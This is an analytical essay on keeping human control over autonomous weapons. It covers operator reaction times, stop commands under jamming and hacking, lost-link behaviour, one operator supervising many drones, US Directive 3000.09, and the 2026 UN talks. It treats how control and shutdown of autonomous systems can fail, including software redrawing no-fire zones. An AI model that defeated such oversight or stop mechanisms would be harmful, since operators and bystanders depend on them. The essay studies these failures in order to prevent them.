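In real cars, drivers seem to respond faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But they warn that averages hide the slowest drivers. In one experiment they cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times followed a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, one driver in 20 would have needed about 7 seconds or more.

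A weapon's supervisor could probably not do much better than these times. Drivers only had to start steering or braking, which is quicker than working out whether a distant vehicle is friendly. Most drivers also received a warning, but a weapon that identifies a friend as an enemy with high confidence would have nothing to trigger one. Designers can't solve this by warning people about everything. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them.

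A failure that people do not understand can take far longer to correct. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. Scharre recounts that the pilots realised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they misunderstood what it was doing and made a series of errors that led to a stall. All 228 people on board died. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the source of strange instrument readings.

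Unlike a pilot, who has to keep the aircraft flying, a weapon's supervisor can often stop the weapon first and find out what went wrong later, provided that stopping is safe and the stop button works.

### Getting a stop command through

In June 2025, a drone boat capsized a towboat off California, and the towboat's captain had no button to stop the drone. Someone on the dock had mistakenly sent a command that disabled the drone's safety lock, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone's autonomy software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped away while still tied to the towboat.

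With the captain in the water, the drone turned and moved rapidly back towards the towboat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between the drone and the swimmer, and a third boat completed the rescue. The episode lasted three minutes. The test staff had a remote link to the drone, but the swimmer had no control over it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

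Scharre considers physical access one of the main safeguards on existing supervised weapons. These weapons defend ships, bases and vehicles with people on board or nearby, and their controls are wired. If the software stops responding, the crew can disable the weapon by hand. Someone supervising a drone from far away has to rely on radio and software, and a hacker who makes the drone attack friendly troops may also be able to block the command to stop.

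An enemy can jam the radio link without hacking into anything. Encryption and authentication make commands much harder to forge, but they don't help a command get through jamming. The link may also depend on an outside company. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using, some of them on drones and ground vehicles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Any army that sent its stop commands through such a service would need a backup.

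Designers can partly get around jamming by making the weapon attack only while it keeps receiving permission, rather than until it receives an order to stop. Suppose the supervisor's console sends permission every 10 seconds, and the weapon attacks every 5 seconds and disarms after three missed messages. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon can make at most six more attacks.

But ordinary interference will sometimes disarm the weapon too. If one message in 10 fails to arrive, and the losses are independent, three in a row will be lost about once every three hours. Waiting for five missed messages would cut this to about once every 300 hours, but would allow 10 more attacks after the link failed. An enemy with a jammer could still disarm the weapon at any time.

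Scharre thinks it would be strange to remove the radio to stop hackers from using it. Malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and the army would give up any chance of regaining control after launch.

### What a weapon does when the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses contact. It could continue attacking, return to base, loiter or disarm.

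If a weapon keeps operating after jamming cuts its link to the supervisor, the human is out of the loop. Scharre calls this "fail-deadly" when the weapon may attack new targets that nobody has approved. Commanders may want this ability because otherwise a cheap jammer could defeat an expensive weapon. But the jamming may also disrupt the weapon's navigation or the signals it receives from friendly transponders, so the supervisor could lose control when a mistake is more likely.

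Scharre describes two more cautious rules. Under a "fail-safe" rule, the weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only with non-lethal measures such as jamming. Such a weapon could still destroy an approved target after friendly troops had captured it. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. If it lost contact and friendly fighter jets came to intercept it, as nearly happened with the unarmed Fire Scout in 2010, it might mistake them for attackers.

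A weapon that returns to base has to find its way, possibly without satellite navigation, and the Fire Scout flew towards Washington instead of returning. Returning also brings a loaded and possibly faulty weapon back to the people it is most important to protect, and may show the enemy where they are. It might be safer to send the weapon to an empty landing area with its firing circuit disconnected.

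Loitering gives the radio time to reconnect, but the drone uses fuel while it circles, and its predictable path makes it an easier target. Designers still have to choose what the drone does when fuel runs low and whether it may attack while it waits.

Disarming a weapon best protects friendly forces from further attacks by it, but doing so can leave them undefended, and the enemy may capture the weapon. A disarmed machine can also still do harm while it is moving, and an aircraft still has to land somewhere. Reuters reported that when one drone boat stalled during a Navy test in 2025, another ran into it.

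The best choice therefore depends on the weapon. It is usually acceptable for a drone hunting vehicles far from friendly troops to disarm and crash, but disarming a ship's last defence against missiles may be too dangerous. When a crew is on board, as with the Phalanx, a wired switch avoids much of the problem.

### One supervisor and many machines

Armies want each operator to control more drones because trained people are scarce. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, uses one operator for a raid by five bomber drones. According to The Straits Times, a Ukrainian system from the company Swarmer has used one operator for a scout and two bombers, and the company has tested swarms of up to 25. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) describes hopes that a few operators could control dozens or hundreds of attack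 drones. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, told reporters that people should stay in control and that the technology was not ready to judge whether a target was relevant.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how one operator can manage a group of cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. This can work well if the drones arrive at different times. If five attack drones arrived together, the operator could fly one but would have little attention left for the other four.

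The strongest evidence that one person can manage a large group of robots comes from a US military research programme called OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In November 2021, two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones, some of them simulated, at an army training site in Kentucky. They wore virtual-reality headsets and gave orders such as surveying a building, while the robots planned their own routes. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians.

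Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity. It exceeded the threshold for overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about two minutes in every hour. The commanders still completed their missions, but the overload may well have come at the busiest moments, and robots sometimes lost contact when buildings blocked the signal. The experiment showed that one person could direct 100 robots, but noticing that one of them is about to attack its own side is much harder.

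Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, came closer to testing that. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones and asked them the colour of one that had vanished. People did worse when the swarm grew by eight or more drones between clips, though small changes made little difference. A supervisor who has coped well with eight drones may therefore struggle if 12 more suddenly arrive. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could easily detect a missing drone, and that the number of drones a person can manage depends on the task.

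There is probably a limit to how many drones one person can supervise closely. A person who spends 4 seconds looking at each of 25 drones needs 100 seconds to check them all. If one drone starts attacking the wrong targets at a random moment, the supervisor will take about 50 seconds on average to check it. If it attacks every 5 seconds, it could make 10 wrong attacks in that time. Software can direct the supervisor to unusual behaviour sooner, but a drone that has mistaken a friend for an enemy may appear to be working normally.

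US civil aviation rules are much stricter. *GURU* (2026) notes that one person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time.

### Where supervision works well

Supervision is much more effective when the weapon is slow. If a drone fires once every 10 minutes and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to stop it, a supervisor who notices the first wrong attack can easily prevent the second. If the drone also displays its target for a minute before firing, the supervisor has a good chance of preventing the first. Scharre makes a similar point about cars. Being able to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed may give only an illusion of control, but an attentive person with a brake can make a slow car safer.

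Limiting where a weapon can fire and how much ammunition it carries gives the supervisor less to watch and caps the damage if the supervisor misses something. In the Swedish ALMA test, a standby pilot watched one drone search a cleared range for a few minutes. That is far easier than watching 25 drones above a moving front line.

Defensive systems such as the Phalanx are fast, but their crews switch on the automatic mode only when they need it and can disable the weapon by hand. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems in 2016, and noted that these systems target objects such as missiles and vehicles, not people. An incoming missile is usually easier to distinguish from friendly forces than an enemy soldier is, although the Patriot shootdowns show that software can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

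Scharre is much less convinced that weapons aimed at people need to fire without approval. A gun that detects people 300 metres from a base can usually wait 5 seconds for an operator to approve a shot, because an attacker sprinting at 6 metres a second covers only 30 metres in that time.

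## What governments have promised about human control

The army that owns a gun decides whether it waits 5 seconds for approval, and governments have written policies and draft treaties to guide such choices. Officials often cite these texts when asked whether armed robots are safe. In nearly all the main texts, governments promise only that their engineers will make operators less likely to lose control of a weapon, not that this will never happen.

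### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The first version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 version keeps that aim. The officials who wrote the policy evidently expected some failures, since they sought to limit the consequences as well as the probability.

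The directive gives no figure for the "acceptable levels" of risk it aims for. It assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A weapon that fails less often can also do more harm when it fails. Suppose one weapon fails on one mission in 10,000 and makes a single wrong attack each time, while another fails on one mission in 100,000 but makes 40 wrong attacks before anyone can stop it. Over a million missions, the first would fail 100 times and make 100 wrong attacks, while the second would fail 10 times and make 400. An official could defend choosing either weapon under the directive.

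The design rules deal mostly with the operator's ability to understand and stop the weapon. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show clearly what the weapon is doing, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon also needs protection against tampering and hacking. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive includes, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Operators may need a stop command most during jamming, but the directive doesn't require the command to work then.

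Testers have to use realistic conditions, including adversaries who adapt to the weapon, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. When the software is later changed, they have to test it again to make sure that safety features still work. The aim is "sufficient confidence", which is sensible because a clean test record can prove so little.

Before fielding a weapon, officials also have to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This rule would be unnecessary if testing could find all such behaviour. The glossary contains a similar concession about weapons with a human on the loop. Their operators should be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so some damage may occur before they intervene.

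### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon starts formal development. They check the testing plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the design leaves enough room for human judgement. The vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve the weapon again before troops can use it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

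Several kinds of weapon can skip this senior review, though they still need ordinary approval and testing:

- weapons that their designers intend to be only semi-autonomous;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or very large attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
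- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

There is a reasonable case for these exemptions, because armies have decades of experience with ship and base defences, and a crew is usually close enough to switch them off. But these defences are also the weapons most likely to have friendly forces nearby. A new system that worked like the Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though Patriots shot down two allied jets in 2003. So would the armed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its crewed fighters, as long as nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. The most senior check therefore applies mainly to weapons that hunt for targets far from their operators.

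Other machines fall outside the directive altogether, including mines and unarmed vehicles such as the Navy drone boats that all stopped together in May 2025. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include software that only recommends targets, even if an operator approves its recommendations in seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover such software, but reviewers would have to assess a network whose parts constantly change.

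The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". As worded, the waiver covers only the review, so the rules on testing and design should still apply. But in a war, almost any new weapon could meet an urgent need, and commanders would also press for the tests to finish early.

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the rules had not yet required any weapon to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. A spokesperson later refused to discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

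The Pentagon also has few staff to help weapon developers follow the principles. In 2023 it authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire 10 people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. Congressional auditors surveyed 10 project officials, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI.

### "A human is always in the loop"

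The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without one.

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 an operator had "always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. Michael Horowitz led its 2023 revision partly to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). The official's description suggests that some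 differences in understanding remain.

Another official gave Bloomberg a more careful version, saying that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Bloomberg's report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covered a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees a possible need for completely autonomous systems. The claim about a human in the loop could be true of almost any weapon, depending on which decisions count as critical. It is true even of a Harpy if the decision to launch is critical and the choice of target is not.

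US policy has never promised that a person will approve every shot, although a soldier who hears that a human is always in the loop will probably assume that one does. Requiring that approval would be dangerous for a ship's last defence against missiles.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update is supposed to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

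The memorandum's wording on the chain of command may be aimed at suppliers at least as much as at software. It defines the chain of command as the proper succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control, which fits a reading of the wording as a demand for obedient machines. But a company can also interfere with the chain of command, and another passage tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum came after a dispute, recounted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in which Anthropic refused to remove limits on the military use of its models.

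The rule about suppliers could slow the response to some failures. A manufacturer that found a dangerous fault in 2,000 drones would need the government's agreement before switching them off remotely. But a manufacturer's off switch is also one more thing an enemy could steal. The rule seems reasonable if the army has its own command to stop the whole fleet, but the memorandum doesn't mention one.

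Agencies must also assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is closer to a guarantee than anything in the directive, but it covers only the given conditions, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

The memorandum defines controllability more usefully, as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to Scharre's idea of control. On a plain reading, a drone with no radio link is not controllable, because nobody can monitor or correct it after launch. If the Pentagon wrote this definition into the new directive and applied it strictly, the policy would be tougher on such drones than it is now. However, the memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers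 to rapid deployment", and officials could easily decide that a rule against disconnected weapons was one of them.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. Officials might have finished one without announcing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine in April. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set deadlines for creating the new command. The department is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first stage of readiness by October. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the directive.

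Experts disagreed about how much the rewrite should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and that the possible changes did not worry him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

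A directive is easier to change than a law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, NOTUS reported in June. Those disclosures could be valuable because the public record of such incidents depends heavily on leaks and rumours. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels.

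### Three standards and a drone with no radio

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is over what to call the role that people must keep. The US prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control". Another term, "meaningful human command", was proposed in 2026.

Suppose an army launches a drone to search four square kilometres for tanks for 20 minutes. It has no radio, like the Russian drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia. The commander has checked the map and found no friendly vehicles in the search area. Ten minutes after launch, a friendly tank takes a wrong turn into the area, and the drone attacks it.

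The drone could well meet the American standard. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The commander made all of those decisions. The attack on the friendly tank is an unintended engagement, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rule about judgement.

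Whether the drone is under meaningful human control depends on the definition. The British campaign group Article 36, which popularised the phrase in 2013, has said that such control needs predictable technology, good information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable. The drone fails this definition because nobody can intervene. Other supporters count limits on where and how long a weapon can operate as a form of control, so the drone might meet theirs. The standard won't settle much until states agree on what it requires.

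Command usually means the authority to give orders and responsibility for the results. If meaningful human command requires only this, the drone attack easily meets the standard, since a commander ordered it and will have to answer for it. This definition works fairly well for soldiers, who can receive a new order or question an old one, but the drone can't do either. To protect the tank crew, the standard would have to include the power to change an order after giving it, which would bring it very close to the strict version of meaningful human control.

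Limits on the flight would probably do more for the tank crew than any of these phrases. If friendly vehicles wander into the area at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that at least one does so during a flight of $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a drone makes one such mistake every 10 hours on average, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent on a 20-minute flight and 22 per cent on a flight of two and a half hours, which is about how long a Harpy can search. The drones on these two flights could have the same commander and software, and meet the same standard of human judgement.

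### What the Red Cross, campaigners and major powers want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In a 2021 position paper, it recommended limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of attacks, and requiring supervision that allows people to intervene in time.

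A ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest of the proposals to forbidding loss of control in advance. But under the ICRC's definition, the user of any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, so a ban on every weapon with that uncertainty would cover all autonomous weapons. States would have to decide how much unpredictability is too much, the same problem the Pentagon faces with its "acceptable levels", though an international body might set the level lower.

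Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots have similar aims. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The strict version of that standard would require states to ban the tank-hunting drone.

Since publishing its policy on military AI in 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this can mean supervision in real time or limits set beforehand, so the drone could probably meet the requirement. Britain, France and Germany were among the powers that preferred a non-binding agreement in the 2026 talks, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. But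 NPR counted France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. Like the United States, it favours national guidelines over binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A government can make its own guidelines strict, but it can also relax them during a war without anyone else's approval.

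China's approach is less strict than it sounds. Its 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This fairly describes the robot that people fear might turn on its makers. But if a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding a stop button or freezing the software before launch. The tank-hunting drone would not count either, because it learns nothing in flight and attacks only what it takes to be tanks.

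### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", provisions that a future agreement could contain, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

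The GGE on LAWS worked by consensus. Its *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) states that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a passage that all the others considered finished.

The key passage called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In March, ThePrint described this as a way to ensure that weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with the law of war. "Appropriate" was close to the American standard, and the inclusion of "control" met part of what campaigners wanted.

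On 4 September, the last day of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two provisions in the chair's new draft: that only a human should be able to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and that people should be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch also asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

A no-fire zone around an operator can protect against goal-driven software only if the software cannot redraw the zone, and the first provision would forbid it from doing so. That provision would not stop the software from mistaking the operator for an enemy inside the permitted area. The second provision would give the crew a legal right to an off switch. The drone with no radio meets the first provision, since nobody can change its mission after launch and its software has no authority to. It fails the second during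 flight unless states count a timer as a means of deactivation.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told delegates that the experts had adopted their report by consensus that Friday. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also drops references to design and development and a reference to ethics, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law.

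Human Rights Watch doesn't list the provisions on deactivation and mission changes among the cuts, which suggests that they survived in some form. But they will be harder to enforce without the references to design, because an off switch has to be designed into a weapon well before it goes into battle.

Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Turkey's phrase applies "human" only to "judgment", which is the wording Human Rights Watch had wanted to avoid. A state that read the text this way could argue that onboard software provided the control.

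States could defend some of the cuts. A requirement that weapons be explainable, for example, might rule out neural networks, including ones that identify targets better than soldiers do. Leaving out reliability is harder to defend, since every army wants its own weapons to be reliable. Governments may not want other governments to judge how reliable those weapons are.

### The review conference of November 2026

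The treaty's members met again from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference, where the main decision was whether to start negotiating a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states had supported negotiations by September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). Nearly 100 countries pushed for quick binding rules at the conference, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

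Decisions under the convention need every member's agreement, so a majority was not enough. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. In a paper of 4 November, the United States had proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a consensus. Banner and Backbone, which relays these accounts, adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

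The meeting ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the members settled on a weaker verb, reported in English as "develop" or "elaborate".

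Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are fair, because the conference gave the experts their first mandate to produce an instrument, but any one of the 128 members can still block it in 2028 or agree only to a voluntary text.

Supporters have more votes in the UN General Assembly. In October, 163 states in one of its committees, where a majority is enough, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one, so it would do little for soldiers serving beside Russian or American robots.

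### Civilians and the weapon's own users

These talks have mostly been about civilians, legal responsibility and the ethics of letting machines kill. Governments and campaigners ask whether a weapon can tell a farmer from a fighter, whether it will recognise a surrendering soldier, and who will be held responsible for its mistakes. They have good reason to ask. Mother Jones reports that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, though many of the drones had human pilots.

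The safety of a weapon's own users comes up much less often. The law of war mainly governs what an army does to its enemies and to civilians, and barely covers the accidental killing of its own soldiers. So when the experts narrowed the Geneva text to that law and cut the references to reliability and predictability, they removed most of what could have protected a weapon's operators. A ban on weapons that target people would still help operators, because a weapon that may attack only tanks is less dangerous to soldiers on foot.

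The American policy, Directive 3000.09, pays more attention to users than the UN text does. It counts attacks on the army's own troops as unintended engagements, and it covers hacking, tampering and confusing controls as well as mistakes about civilians. In this respect it is more useful to a worried soldier, though campaigners usually regard it as the weaker of the two.

Generals and soldiers may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even if armies don't need a treaty to make them protect their own people, as Horowitz's trust in the military implies. A general who expects a new drone to save 500 soldiers might accept that it will kill five by mistake, but the soldiers who work beside it might not. The directive gives those soldiers no say in how much risk to accept.

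A week after the president ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from harming US troops. He also described a danger that rarely comes up in the UN debate. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, so that the host country would close its bases to US forces.

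Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but told NOTUS the week after sending the letter that Hegseth's office had not yet replied.

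## How assurance has been weighed against battlefield advantage

A general may want an autonomous weapon even without a guarantee that it will stay under control. Armies already accept many risks to their own soldiers, such as shells that fall short and helicopters that crash in training. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that losing control of one is a similar risk, worth taking if the weapon helps to win.

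### The case for accepting less control

The argument has four premises:

1. Combat is becoming too fast for people to decide on each attack.
2. Jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator.
3. Armies need more weapons than people can supervise.
4. Rivals will not hold back.

Supporters conclude that an army should accept some risk of losing control. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if losing control would do less harm than fighting without the weapon.

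General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that advantage would go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). The best evidence for this argument from speed comes from missile defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 83 seconds to respond. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has about 10 seconds for each.

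The case for removing human approval is weaker for attacks on ground targets. A drone that flies 10 kilometres at 20 metres a second is in the air for more than eight minutes, so an operator who takes 10 seconds to approve its attack adds at most 2 per cent to that time. Software can also save time without replacing the operator. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to find a target and a commander needs one minute to approve the attack. Software that does the analysts' work in two minutes cuts the total from 21 minutes to three, and removing the commander's approval would save only one more minute. But that minute would then be a third of the total, so it will look like the obvious step to cut next.

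Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy. Caine said that some drones in Ukraine use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets when jamming cuts the link. Horowitz told Schneider that last-mile autonomy becomes an "absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy electronic warfare. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes during 2026, which suggests that its troops also see autonomy as necessary.

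However, jamming is mostly a reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has started. Suppose that piloted drones hit 20 targets per 100 sorties under jamming, and that last-mile guidance triples this to 60, which is within the range one Ukrainian manufacturer claims. If each drone carries one warhead, letting the drones choose their own targets can add at most 40 more hits. An army that compares full autonomy with a jammed piloted drone, instead of a drone with last-mile guidance, will therefore greatly overstate the benefit of removing the operator.

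Ukraine's Hornet drones may already go further than last-mile guidance. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as the drones find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Few Ukrainian soldiers are likely to be that far behind Russian lines, so most of the risk from misidentification falls on civilians.

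The Ukrainian figures also show how many weapons an army may need. Ukraine's forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on enemy personnel, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). That is an average of one hit every 38 seconds. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that by September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, was putting drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent and calling for an "Army of Robots".

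These totals cover all drones, and people piloted most of them or at least chose their targets, so they are evidence that an army can fight on a very large scale with a person behind each attack. If AI guidance had accounted for 1 per cent of the hits in 2025, a tenfold rise would have brought it to only about 10 per cent of that total. Supporters can reply that Ukraine used very many trained pilots to do this, and that an army that wanted ten times as many hits could not easily find ten times as many people.

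### Would rivals hold back?

Russia is already flying drones built to choose their own targets, so it's hard to argue that every rival will hold back. But rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that endangered them both. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Cold War treaties that cut nuclear arsenals. Inspectors could check those treaties with physical measurements, such as the neutron readings they used to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside.

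Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that nobody has a comparable test for AI. The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can be its software, which its owner could change the day after an inspection. Each army therefore has reason to suspect the other of cheating.

A simple model shows how this could push both sides into risks neither wants. Suppose two armies each choose whether to test a new weapon fully or rush it into service. If only one rushes, it gains an advantage worth 10 and its rival loses 10. An army that rushes also loses 4 through accidents, whatever its rival does.

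| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Army tests fully** | 0 | −10 |
| **Army rushes** | 6 | −4 |

In both columns, the army does better by rushing, and so does its rival. Both then end up with −4, although both could have had 0. But if accidents subtract 12 instead of 4, rushing scores −2 or −12, and the army does better by testing fully even if its rival rushes. "Our rivals will do it" is therefore a good reason to rush only if the harm from accidents is smaller than the advantage. If a rival's drones often attacked the rival's own troops, copying them would be a mistake.

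### Trust, escalation and shorter tests

Critics reply that a weapon gives an army no advantage if its own troops cannot trust it. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has said he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people need to be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

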